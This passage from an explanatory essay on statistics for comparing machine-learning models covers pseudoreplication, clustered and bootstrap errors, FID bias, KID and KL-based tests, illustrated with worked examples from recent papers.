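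Suppose a researcher trains one network with a new method and one with the baseline, draws ten sets of images from each, and runs Student's t-test on the 20 FID values. To see how this test behaves when the new method has no effect, we can apply it to two of the 25 SiT-B/2 networks. The calculation is ours, from the published standard deviations:

standard error of the difference = 0.137 × √(2/10) = 0.0613

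typical difference between two networks = 0.438 × √2 = 0.619

t = 0.619/0.0613 = 10.1

With 18 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is about 10⁻⁸. The typical difference here is the root mean square over pairs, which large gaps increase. For the median pair, t is 6.8 and the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. For the most extreme pair, with average FIDs of 33.75 and 35.42, t is 27 and the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁵.

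About 84% of all pairs would differ significantly at the 0.05 level. All of these would be false positives for the claim that one method beats the other, because there is only one method. More images make the problem worse, and with 100 sets per network instead of ten, the share would rise to about 95%.

The t-test's arithmetic is correct. The two networks have different average FIDs, and the tiny p-value is good evidence of that, but it would be a mistake to treat the result as evidence about the recipes.

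The test is more misleading for some metrics than for others. Dufour and colleagues scored the same networks on several other metrics. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to a real image in feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to a generated one. DINOv2 is an alternative to the Inception network for computing features. Guidance is a setting that strengthens the influence of the requested category on the image, and here it was tuned separately for each set of images. We calculated the last column for ten sets of images per network.

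| Metric | SD between runs | SD between sampling seeds | Ratio | Same-recipe pairs with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.438 | 0.137 | 3.2 | 84% |
| FID with tuned guidance | 0.050 | 0.027 | 1.9 | 73% |
| FID with DINOv2 features | 6.1 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 89% |
| Precision | 0.0032 | 0.0028 | 1.1 | 57% |
| Recall | 0.0012 | 0.0044 | 0.3 | 3% |

For the precision metric, sampling noise and training variation are nearly equal, yet the test still fails more than half the time. Averaging ten sets of images reduces the sampling noise but not the training variation, so the test greatly underestimates the uncertainty.

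Recall is the exception, with no sign in the data that retraining affects it. Sampling noise alone would give the ten-set averages a standard deviation of about 0.0014, slightly more than the 0.0012 observed between networks. A test over sampling seeds therefore has about the right error rate for recall, but a researcher would have to train several networks to know this.

### How many runs a comparison needs

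The number of training runs per method needed to detect a true difference δ is approximately:

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²σ²/δ²

σ is the standard deviation between runs. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, z_α/2 is 1.96, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.84. Krishnamachari gives the equivalent formula for paired runs, which uses the standard deviation of the differences. When the runs in a pair have nothing in common, the variance of the difference is 2σ² and the two formulas agree.

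With σ = 0.438, detecting a difference of 0.5 FID takes about 12 runs per method:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.438²/0.5² ≈ 12

Detecting a difference of 0.1 FID takes about 300 runs, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. The formula uses the normal distribution, and a t-test with few runs needs one or two more. The uncertainty in σ matters more. Across its confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.61, the number of runs needed to detect a difference of 0.5 FID ranges from about 7 to about 23.

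Better models have a smaller absolute spread. The largest SiT model finished with a mean FID of 14.5 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 63 runs per method. According to Dufour and colleagues, published methods routinely differ by that amount.

With three runs per method, a common choice in the papers discussed so far, a test would detect a true difference of 0.5 FID between SiT-B/2 recipes only about 20% of the time. Three runs can be enough when the effect is large compared with the spread between runs, as with *RealGuard*'s safety filters. They also give a rough estimate of that spread, which a single run cannot.

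### What a single run can support

Most research groups cannot train a large model 12 times. The experiments in *The FID Lottery* took about 100,000 H100 GPU-hours, even though its models are small by commercial standards. Requiring many runs for every claim would exclude the most expensive models from the literature.

A single training run of each method still supports the narrower claim that one trained network scores better than the other. Someone choosing which of two released networks to download needs this comparison, because any luck in training is part of the network they get. For this claim, the right observations are sampling seeds for FID and questions or prompts for per-item metrics. The conclusion should then be that network A beats network B, leaving open how much of the lead is due to the method.

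A researcher can also estimate the spread from runs of a smaller model. If a small version of the model varies by 1.3% between runs, a 10% lead at full size is unlikely to be luck, but a 1% lead could easily be. The estimate is only approximate, since the relative spread at the end of training differed by a factor of more than two across the four SiT sizes. It is still better than assuming zero spread, as a test over sampling seeds does when the claim is about a method.

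### Related questions and repeated answers

Per-item metrics have the same problem when items come in groups. A reading test may ask five questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage tends to get several of them wrong. Researchers also often ask a model the same question many times because its answers vary.

The size of the error depends on the correlation between scores in the same group, or cluster. If every cluster has m scores and any two scores within it have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of:

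1 + (m − 1)ρ

The model from earlier answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The variance between questions is 0.16 out of a total of 0.25, so two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.64. If the model answers 100 questions ten times each, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.64, or 6.76. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but the correct one is 4.1. The 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 148 answers to different questions.

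Asking each question ten times was still worthwhile, because asking it once would have given a standard error of 5 points. The simplest correct analysis is to average the ten scores for each question and treat the 100 averages as the observations. To compare two models, the researcher runs a paired t-test on these averages.

When clusters have different sizes, a clustered standard error handles them directly:

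standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²)

Here n is the total number of scores, and a deviation is a score minus the overall mean. When scores in the same cluster tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and squaring each cluster's total makes the standard error larger. The estimate is unreliable with only a handful of clusters.

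Miller brought this method to language-model evaluation in 2024. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. In 2025, Wang separated the variance between questions from the variance within them, as the example above does.

Typical evaluations still report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small, according to a 2026 paper by Messing, as summarised in Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Correcting an error of that size would reduce a t-statistic of 3 to between 1.2 and 1.8, raising the p-value from 0.003 to between 0.07 and 0.23.

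Kaplan's experiments test whether further training has changed a model's tendencies, such as its willingness to accept being shut down. Two of the tendencies, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, have 30 basic questions each. Every question is worded in six ways, giving 180 prompts per tendency. Because the six wordings ask the same thing, Kaplan treats the basic question as the independent unit. If answers to different wordings had a correlation of 0.5, the 180 prompts would be equivalent to about 51 independent ones. If the model always answered all six wordings alike, they would be equivalent to 30.

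Both Kaplan and Chandrahas use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data with replacement. They draw whole clusters instead of individual answers, so each sampled question is included with all its wordings or repeated answers.

Results from training runs can form clusters too. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) tested a penalty in the metric used to choose which saved version of an image classifier to keep. In experiments with ten classes, the average score of the chosen classifiers rose as the penalty increased. The rise was no longer distinguishable from noise once the analysis accounted for many of the results sharing training seeds.

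### Testing the test

A researcher who is unsure which unit is independent can run the test on comparisons where the true difference is zero. A valid test at the 0.05 level should reject the null hypothesis in about 5% of them. The calculation with pairs of SiT-B/2 networks is such a check, and the test over sampling seeds fails it by rejecting in 84% of comparisons.

In *Fewer Steps, Better Plans*, Chen, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on their own tests. They study models that help a robot navigate by predicting what its camera would see along different routes. For each of 500 situations per dataset, the planner generates 120 candidate routes, uses the model to score them, and averages the best three. The metric is the distance between the planned path and the recorded one. An evaluation seed fixes the candidate routes and the random noise in the predictions.

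The researchers built 243 comparisons with a true mean difference of zero from three evaluation seeds, and tested each one over the 500 situations:

| Comparison | Rejections at the 0.05 level | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration, evaluated with two seeds | 3 of 90 | 4.5 |
| Effect of the number of prediction steps, under two seeds | 7 of 81 | 4.1 |
| Difference between two models, under two seeds | 11 of 72 | 3.6 |

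The last two rows compare a difference measured with one seed to the same difference measured with another, so the true value is again zero. Nine of the 11 rejections in the last row came from 24 comparisons on SACSoN, a dataset of indoor scenes with people. A single-seed test of which model plans better on SACSoN would therefore be unreliable, even though the same kind of test works well when it compares one configuration with itself.

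The 243 comparisons reuse three seeds, so they are not independent, and one unusual seed could account for several of the nine rejections. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the counts as a sign of where single-seed tests fail and do not use them to estimate a general error rate. In their main results, they average each situation's score over all three seeds before testing.

A check like this covers only the sources of chance that it varies. Kaplan also compared two sets of answers from the same model and found no difference, as expected. Both checks reuse trained networks, so neither can measure variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues examined that variation by retraining their models with a second seed. The baseline's average error moved by up to 0.09 units, while the three main models differed by at most 0.03 on the standard tests. They conclude that gaps between models below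 0.09 are within the variation between seeds.

### T-tests on bootstrap resamples

The bootstrap can also lead to pseudoreplication, because researchers can draw as many resamples as they like. Suppose two models have scores on 300 test items. Each resample draws 300 items with replacement and recalculates the difference between the models' averages. The standard deviation of these differences across resamples estimates the standard error of the observed difference, and the range containing the middle 95% of them is a 95% confidence interval.

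A thousand resamples give a thousand differences, and it is tempting to run a t-test on them with n = 1,000. But all of them come from the same 300 items. The t-test divides their standard deviation, which is already a standard error, by √1,000. If d is the observed difference, SE its standard error and B the number of resamples, the result is approximately:

t = √B × d/SE

A researcher can make the t statistic as large as desired by increasing the number of resamples, B. The average of the resampled differences settles at the observed difference, which is almost never exactly zero, so with enough resamples nearly every comparison becomes significant.

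Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning and Classical Modeling Approaches*, appear to have done this. They compared ways of predicting how drug-like molecules fit into two coronavirus proteins, then used the predicted positions to estimate how strongly each molecule would inhibit the virus. The tools included AlphaFold 3, a generative model of molecular structures. They report paired t-tests "using 1000 bootstrap resamples" to compare its errors with those of the other tools. All but one of the comparisons of average error were significant at the 0.05 level.

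The paper does not state outright that the resamples were the observations, but the published numbers are hard to explain otherwise. For the MERS virus protein, the mean absolute error was 0.606 with AlphaFold 3 and 0.612 with FlexS, an older tool that aligns each molecule with a known one. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.03. The difference of 0.006 would be significant in a paired t-test over molecules only if the two tools' errors had a correlation above 0.99, which is implausible for tools that work so differently.

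A test on the resamples would easily find it significant. If the two tools' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0325, and our calculation gives:

| Number of resamples | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10,000 | 18 | below 10⁻⁷⁰ |

Every row uses the same molecules and scores. A valid test on them would give t = 0.006/0.0325, or 0.18, and a p-value of about 0.85.

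The one comparison that was not significant also fits this explanation. On the SARS-CoV-2 protein, the mean errors of AlphaFold 3 and FlexS were 0.724 and 0.722, a difference too small to be significant even with 1,000 resamples. Another tool, Boltz-2, had a lower published mean error on that protein, 0.716, yet Liu and colleagues list AlphaFold 3's error as significantly lower than Boltz-2's.

Some of the paper's conclusions do not depend on these tests because the differences between methods are many times their standard errors. For example, AlphaFold 3 placed 88% of the molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position, compared with 52% for FlexS and 25% for Glide, a conventional docking program. Closer comparisons do need a valid test, and the paper's p-values are uninformative for them.

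To bootstrap correctly, a researcher resamples the independent units, keeps both models' scores on each unit together, and reads the confidence interval from the resampled differences. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant. Using 10,000 resamples instead of 1,000 makes the ends of the interval more stable but does not systematically narrow it.

Resampling cannot make up for a shortage of units either. Three training runs can form only ten different resamples if order is ignored, however many are drawn. Krishnamachari warns that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with fewer than about eight units, and recommends t-distribution intervals instead if their assumptions are reasonable.

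## Testing scores that are not averages

A t-test needs several scores per model, but a set-level metric such as FID gives only one, since a single image has no FID. Splitting 50,000 images into ten batches would give ten scores, but FID is systematically higher on smaller sets, so these scores would not be comparable to the published one. All ten would also still come from one trained network.

Researchers can repeat the whole experiment and use one score per training run. If that takes too much time or compute, they can resample the outputs and recalculate the metric each time. They can also choose a metric for which the difference between two models is an average over items, which makes a t-test possible.

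### One score per training run

*Jet Image Generation in High Energy Physics Using Diffusion Models* (Martinez, Manian and Malik, 2025) compares two ways of generating images of jets, the sprays of particles produced by proton collisions. A score-based model turns random noise into an image over many small steps, while a consistency model can do it in one. The researchers trained each model ten times with different seeds, calculated three set-level metrics for every run, and used Welch's test to compare the two models' ten scores on each metric.

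The Wasserstein distance measures how far the generated pixel values are from the real ones, and lower is better. The diversity index is the average variance of the pixel values, and the paper treats higher as better. The table gives means and standard deviations over the ten runs, with the paper's 95% intervals in brackets. The paper reports only that all three p-values are below 0.01. We calculated the last two columns from the rounded figures, so they are approximate.

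| Metric | Score-based | Consistency | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 9.8 ± 0.4 (9.0 to 10.5) | 7.3 ± 0.3 (6.7 to 7.9) | 15.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.35 ± 0.01 (0.33 to 0.37) | 0.28 ± 0.01 (0.26 to 0.30) | 15.7 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Diversity index | 0.78 ± 0.02 (0.75 to 0.81) | 0.82 ± 0.02 (0.79 to 0.85) | −4.5 | 0.0003 |

Because the observations are training runs, the FID result is strong evidence that the consistency method gives lower FIDs on these data.

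The printed intervals are too wide for the means they accompany. Martinez and colleagues describe them as bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples. For ten FIDs with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the mean is 0.13, which gives a 95% interval of about 9.5 to 10.1, but the printed interval is 9.0 to 10.5. All six intervals extend 1.5 to 2 standard deviations on either side of the mean, as they would if they described individual runs. The intervals for the diversity index overlap, so a reader who relied on them could wrongly conclude that the difference is not significant.

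The diversity result has a more serious problem because both models score almost 40 times as high as real jet images, which have an index of 0.021. The consistency model's score is the further of the two from the real value. A gap this large may mean that the real and generated images had different pixel scales. If the scales were the same, the consistency model's "better" score is significantly worse.

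The paper also compares the masses of generated and real jets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The score-based model differed significantly from the real data for two of the five jet types, and the consistency model for none. This is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it seems, because each test compares only one model with the real data. Two models that are almost equally close to the data can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

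### Resampling the outputs

With only one trained network per model, researchers can bootstrap the outputs, as long as they recalculate the whole metric on every resample.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses t-tests for some metrics and the bootstrap for others. It compares two kinds of prompt edit on one language model, but the statistical problem is the same as when comparing two models. In one experiment, swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of the model's answers. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning changed 14.1%, and the difference was not significant.

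When a metric gives a score for every prompt, Yang and colleagues use a paired t-test. One of their other metrics is mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original prompts predict the answers to the edited ones. It comes from a table of all the answers together, so they bootstrap it. For two generative models that received the same n prompts, their procedure becomes:

1. Draw n prompts with replacement, and take both models' outputs for each one.
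2. Calculate the metric for each model on these outputs, and subtract one value from the other.
3. Repeat the first two steps at least 1,000 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. The share of differences at or beyond zero, on the side opposite to the predicted one, is a one-sided p-value.

Using the same draw for both models preserves the pairing. If the models generate images without prompts, the images cannot be paired, so the researcher has to resample each model's images separately.

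The real images in an FID calculation are also a sample. If the claim is about all images of that kind, the researcher should resample the real images too, using the same draw for both models. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) resamples 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images in this way. It notes that the intervals apply to a fixed trained generator and exclude variation between training seeds.

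*Bernoulli Flow Models* (2026) bootstraps the FIDs of its new model, BFM, and a baseline called BLD, using 50,000 generated images per model and 50 resamples:

| Dataset | Model | FID of all images | Bootstrap mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | BFM | 5.86 | 6.14 ± 0.04 | 6.03 to 6.22 |
| Bedrooms | BLD | 6.21 | 6.48 ± 0.04 | 6.39 to 6.55 |
| Churches | BFM | 5.32 | 5.59 ± 0.04 | 5.50 to 5.67 |
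| Churches | BLD | 5.47 | 5.71 ± 0.03 | 5.66 to 5.77 |

In every row, the FID of the full set lies outside its own interval, because a resample of 50,000 images contains only about 31,600 different ones and FID rises when there are fewer images. The rise is almost the same for both models, so it largely cancels when we subtract one FID from the other. BFM's lead is about six standard errors for bedrooms and three for churches, which is good evidence that these BFM networks have lower FIDs than these BLD networks.

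BFM leads by 5.6% for bedrooms and 2.7% for churches. The lead for churches is below the 3.6% threshold for single runs of the SiT models, so chance variation in training could still explain it.

### Shuffling the model labels

A permutation test starts from the null hypothesis that the two models produce outputs from the same distribution. If they do, the label showing which model made an image carries no information. The researcher pools the images, reassigns the labels at random, and recalculates the difference in FID. When the models share prompts, the researcher swaps the two outputs for a prompt, or leaves them alone, at the toss of a coin. After B shuffles, of which k give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is:

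p = (1 + k)/(1 + B)

Adding 1 counts the observed labelling as one of the possible labellings, so the p-value can never be zero. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001.

*Medical diffusion on a budget* (2023) gives a bootstrap interval of 1.34 to 5.32 for a score of 2.87 on a variant of FID. It suggests that the proper way to compare settings is a permutation test, but omits one because of the computation required. Computing time is now less of an obstacle. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), estimating a distance from 50,000 images took at most two seconds on average. At that speed, computing two FIDs for each of 1,000 shuffles would take about an hour.

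The null hypothesis of a permutation test is stricter than equal FIDs. In the earlier single-feature example, the real images had mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and a model with mean 11 and standard deviation 2 had an FID of 2. A model with mean 10 and standard deviation 4.41 has very different outputs but also an FID of 2. Shuffling the labels of these two models creates mixed sets unlike either model's outputs. The FID difference between shuffled sets may then vary more or less than the difference between unshuffled sets would, so a test at the 0.05 level may reject more or less than 5% of the time when the FIDs are equal. A bootstrap interval for the difference is better suited to testing whether the FIDs are equal.

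Yang and colleagues also show that rejecting the hypothesis of identical distributions can mean little. They took 100 medical cases, asked two Llama models three questions about each, and sampled ten answers before and ten after each of four kinds of edit. In 14 of the 24 combinations of model, question and edit, a permutation test found that the edit had changed the distribution of answers. In 12 of those 14, no test found that the edit had a larger effect than harmless rewording. The comparison with rewording also used different metrics and tests, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2. Two separately developed generative models almost certainly differ in some way, so rejecting the hypothesis that their distributions are identical gives little evidence about which is better.

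### Bias in FID

All these tests compare the average FIDs that a researcher would get with a given number of images, not the models' true FIDs, which are the values for an unlimited number of images.

The reason is easiest to see in the first term of the FID formula. With one feature, the average over n generated images misses the model's true mean by a random error with variance σ²/n. The error can be in either direction, but the formula squares the distance between the means, so on average it adds:

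expected value = (true distance between the means)² + σ²/n

Errors in the covariance matrix also raise the FID estimate. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland et al., 2018) compared CIFAR-10's training photographs with its test photographs. Both sets are real, so the true FID should be close to zero, but the estimate with 10,000 images was about 8.1.

If the bias were the same for every model, it would cancel in a comparison. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that it is not:

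expected FID with n images ≈ true FID + K/n

FID computed from a finite number of images is biased, and the size of the bias depends on the model. Chong and Forsyth trained two networks with the same architecture and found that which one had the better FID depended on the number of images. They concluded that comparing models at a fixed number of images is unreliable.

An estimate with low variance can still be heavily biased. Chen, Li and colleagues constructed an artificial case with 5,000 normally distributed features and a true distance of 5. With 100,000 samples, the usual estimate averaged 37.86 with a standard deviation of only 0.014, so a confidence interval from repeated estimates would be very narrow and far from the true value.

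They compared the usual FID of seven real image generators trained on ImageNet with a corrected reference value from 300,000 images. The usual estimate was too high by 0.63 on average with 50,000 images and by 3.59 with 10,000. The standard deviation of this bias across generators was 0.027 and 0.134, respectively. Some of that spread is measurement noise, so the biases may differ even less. At 50,000 images, most of the bias therefore cancels when we compare two of these generators. The remaining difference in bias could explain an FID gap of 0.03, but not one of 0.5.

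A t-test over many sets of images can still detect the part that does not cancel. Suppose two models have the same true FID, and their biases differ by a typical amount for two of these generators, √2 times the standard deviation. Chong and Forsyth found that FID varied by about 0.05 between sets of 50,000 images, which corresponds to about 0.11 for sets of 10,000. Our calculation gives:

| Images per set | Difference in bias | Sets per model | t | p-value |
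|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 10 | 3.8 | 0.001 |
| 50,000 | 0.038 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| 50,000 | 0.038 | 100 | 5.4 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Adding more sets reduces the noise but not the bias, so the test eventually shows a significant difference between two equally good models. Adding more training runs doesn't help, since each run's FID has the same kind of bias. Using larger sets helps because it reduces the bias.

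Researchers can also correct for the bias by calculating FID with several numbers of images, plotting it against 1/n, and extending the line to 1/n = 0. The simplest version needs two separate sets, one twice as large as the other:

corrected FID = 2 × (FID of the larger set) − (FID of the smaller set)

Chen, Li and colleagues found average errors of 1.72 for sets of 20,000 images and 0.80 for sets of 40,000. With these values, the formula gives 2 × 0.80 − 1.72, or −0.12. An extended version, which also removes the part of the bias proportional to 1/n², had an average error of 0.14 with only 10,000 images. Their most accurate method at 50,000 images had an error of 0.08, but its error at 10,000 was above 100. Corrected scores can vary more from sample to sample than uncorrected ones, so a test should use the spread of the corrected scores.

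The same bias makes the bootstrap FIDs of BFM and BLD too high. A resample of n images counts some of them several times and has about the same bias as n/2 new images, which is twice the bias of the full set. The rise from 5.86 to 6.14 therefore suggests that 5.86 is about 0.28 too high. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) tries to match the usual FID for 10,000 images by resampling 15,823, which leaves about 10,000 distinct images. By our reasoning, it would need about 20,000.

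### Distances based on kernels

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) as an unbiased alternative to FID. It uses a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two images. With x and y as the images' feature lists and d as the number of features, the kernel is:

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

KID is the average similarity between pairs of real images, plus the average between pairs of generated images, minus twice the average similarity between a real image and a generated one. It is zero on average when both sets come from the same distribution. Excluding pairs that compare an image with itself keeps the estimate unbiased for any number of images.

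Since KID is an average over pairs of images, its distribution is approximately normal for large sets, and researchers can calculate a standard error. Each image belongs to many pairs, so the formula for independent scores does not apply. The two models' KIDs are also correlated, because both use the same real images. Bounliphone and colleagues published a test in 2016 that accounts for this correlation. Bińkowski and colleagues used it during training to check whether a model had improved over an earlier version, and reduced the learning rate after three checks in a row failed to show improvement.

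### A difference that is an average

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a model's probabilities fit the data. If p(x) is the true probability of an item x, or its probability density for continuous data such as images, and q(x) is the model's, then:

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log p(X) − log q(X)]

E_P means the average over real data. The divergence is zero for a perfect model and positive for any other. Estimating it for one model is very hard, because nobody knows p(x) for photographs or text. The unknown part is the same for every model, however, so it cancels when we subtract:

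KL(P‖Q₁) − KL(P‖Q₂)

= E_P[log p(X) − log q₁(X)] − E_P[log p(X) − log q₂(X)]

= E_P[log q₂(X) − log q₁(X)]

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, one model gives heads a probability of 60%, and another gives it 50%. Their divergences are 0.022 and 0.082, a difference of −0.061. Someone who does not know the 70% can estimate this difference by tossing the coin and averaging log(0.5/0.6), or −0.182, for each head and log(0.5/0.4), or 0.223, for each tail. The average approaches −0.061, and after 100 tosses it would typically be more than three standard errors below zero.

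Gao, Sun and Su (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*, turn this into a test. They calculate the difference in log-probability for each item in a test set, then use the mean and standard deviation of these differences to get a confidence interval. This is essentially a paired t-test on real items, and it applies to the trained models as they are. For fewer than about 100 items, they add a correction for skewed data. They also prove that KL is the only divergence in a large family, the f-divergences, for which the unknown part cancels.

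The method requires the probability or density that each model assigns to a given real item. Language models with public weights provide it, as do normalizing flows and some diffusion models. Generative adversarial networks do not, and companies often withhold it for commercial models.

Gao and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with ten dimensions and 1,000 test items, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. Their 90% intervals contained the true difference close to 90% of the time. Intervals based on estimating each model's divergence separately did not reach their target coverage. Two kernel methods had valid intervals but less power. The KL test had an advantage in this simulation because it used both models' exact densities and the kernel methods did not.

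On CIFAR-10 images, a diffusion model that takes 50 steps had an FID of 4.67, and one that takes 100 steps had an FID of 4.16. The 100-step model's average log-density was higher by 17.02, with a 90% interval of 16.63 to 17.40, but the interval for the difference in KID included zero.

A significant difference in KL does not imply that FID will rank the models the same way. In the same experiments, a normalizing flow had a much better FID (83) than a variational autoencoder (176), but the flow was far worse by KL. Its average log-density was at least 118,000 below that of the 100-step diffusion model, while the autoencoder's was about 8,500 below. KL heavily penalizes a model that gives real images a very low density, even if the images it generates look good.

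For text, the method compares the log-probabilities used to compute perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. Gao and colleagues applied it to versions of GPT-2 on lines from Wikipedia articles and concluded that larger versions were significantly better. (The intervals in their table have the opposite sign from the one their definition implies.) The largest version and a lower-precision copy of it did not differ significantly. The interval for their difference was −0.002 to 0.008, compared with 12.4 to 13.4 for the difference between the largest version and the next smaller one. The narrow interval near zero is much stronger evidence for using the copy than the lack of significance is. Lines from the same article are related, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger to change that conclusion.

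## What a very small p-value shows

Let d be the mean difference between two models' scores, measured in standard deviations of the paired differences. Its standard error is then 1/√n, so a paired t-test gives:

t = d√n

A small p-value can therefore come from a large difference or from a large number of items. Suppose a new model leads by 0.02 standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the new model scores higher than the baseline on 50.8% of items and lower on 49.2%. The p-value for this lead depends on how many items the researcher tests:

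| Items | t | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 6.32 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁹ |

With only 100 items, a model would need a lead of 0.70 standard deviations to reach a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A model with that lead would win on about 76% of items. The p-value alone does not distinguish this model from the one that wins on 50.8%.

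Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013), in *Too Big to Fail*, describe this problem in information systems research, where samples often exceed 10,000. They surveyed large-sample studies and found that many relied only on a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient to support their hypotheses. Giles (2016) mentions an example from an earlier version of the paper, an analysis of the prices of 341,136 cameras sold on eBay. In a sample of that size, a correlation of 0.0034 is significant at the 0.05 level.

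### A difference of 0.00016

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measured how far the description of a programming task can change before a language model writes a program that behaves differently. They took 900 Java tasks and replaced words in their descriptions with near-synonyms. They then tested the rewordings from most to least similar to the original until the model failed. The score for a task is the similarity between the original description and the first rewording that caused a failure. A lower score is better because the model coped with larger changes.

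The study compared four models using ten measures of similarity or distance between texts. Four models form six pairs, so there were 60 paired t-tests. Twelve were significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests, and eight of those compared OpenAI's Codex with the open model Falcon.

One of the eight comparisons used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two texts' numerical representations and is 1 when the directions match. The table shows it alongside another comparison on the same measure. We calculated the standard errors from the published differences and t-values, ignoring the signs.

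| Pair | Mean difference | Standard error | t | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex and Falcon | 0.00016 | 0.000023 | 6.83 | 9.47 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gemini Pro and Llama 2 | 0.00125 | 0.0042 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The second difference is eight times as large as the first, but its standard error is 180 times as large. Codex and Falcon must have had almost identical scores on nearly every task for the first standard error to be so small, perhaps because the same rewording usually made both models fail.

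The four models' average cosine similarities run from 0.929 to 0.980, so a difference of 0.00016 is about 0.3% of the range. The published margins of error imply that one model's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.04 across tasks, which is 250 times the difference. The same difference would matter on a scale where all good models score between 0.9999 and 1.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the paired differences would hide this. If all 900 tasks entered the test, d is 6.83/√900, or 0.23, which looks far more substantial than the 0.02 in the earlier example, but only because the two models' scores hardly ever differed. An effect size in the metric's own units avoids this.

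The paper's main results table gives average cosine similarities of 0.930 for Codex and 0.970 for Falcon, a difference of 0.040 instead of 0.00016. The tests cover only tasks with valid scores for both models, but leaving out a few tasks could not account for so large a discrepancy. Codex is ahead in both tables, but its lead is negligible in one and covers most of the range between the four models in the other, and the p-value cannot show which is correct.

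### What ten runs can show

Very small p-values also come from experiments with few observations. Koa and colleagues ran the stock forecaster VTA ten times and got a p-value of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ for mean absolute error, treating the baseline's score as a fixed number. The p-value is that small mostly because of the assumption that the scores follow a normal distribution.

An exact test shows how much evidence remains without relying on a formula for the distribution. It lists every rearrangement of the data that would be equally likely under the null hypothesis. To compare ten runs with a baseline's fixed score, researchers can use a sign-flip test. Its null hypothesis is that the scores are symmetric around the baseline's score, so each run is equally likely to land a given distance above or below it. Ten runs have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of signs. The most extreme pattern has every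 run on the predicted side, so the one-sided p-value cannot be lower than 1/1,024.

VTA's result is at this limit. The baseline's error is more than six standard deviations above VTA's mean, and none of ten scores can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from their mean, so all ten runs must have beaten the baseline. The exact p-value is therefore 0.00098. The t-test's p-value is about 200,000 times smaller because the t-test also assumes normality.

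For two groups of runs, a permutation test considers every way of dividing the scores between the models. Twenty scores can form two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, which sets the limit for ten runs against ten:

| Runs | Number of arrangements | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against a fixed number | 8 | 0.125 |
| 5 against a fixed number | 32 | 0.031 |
| 10 against a fixed number | 1,024 | 0.00098 |
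| 3 against 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.0040 |
| 10 against 10 | 184,756 | 0.0000054 |

The jet-image comparison by Martinez and colleagues had ten runs of each model, and Welch's test gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for FID. The published means and standard deviations imply that every run of one model had a lower FID than every run of the other. A two-sided permutation test would then give a p-value of 2/184,756, or about 0.00001, which is still strong evidence but about half a million times larger. With three runs of each model, a two-sided permutation test can never reach the 0.05 level.

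The assumption of normality matters because ten runs contain almost no information about rare events. Suppose that one VTA run in 100 failed badly, with a mean absolute error of 0.50, while the rest averaged 0.1708 as in the published results. VTA's true average would then be 0.1741, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.1738. But about 90% of ten-run experiments would include no failure, and these would typically give a p-value near 10⁻⁹ in VTA's favor. Nothing in the paper suggests that VTA fails in this way, but ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level.

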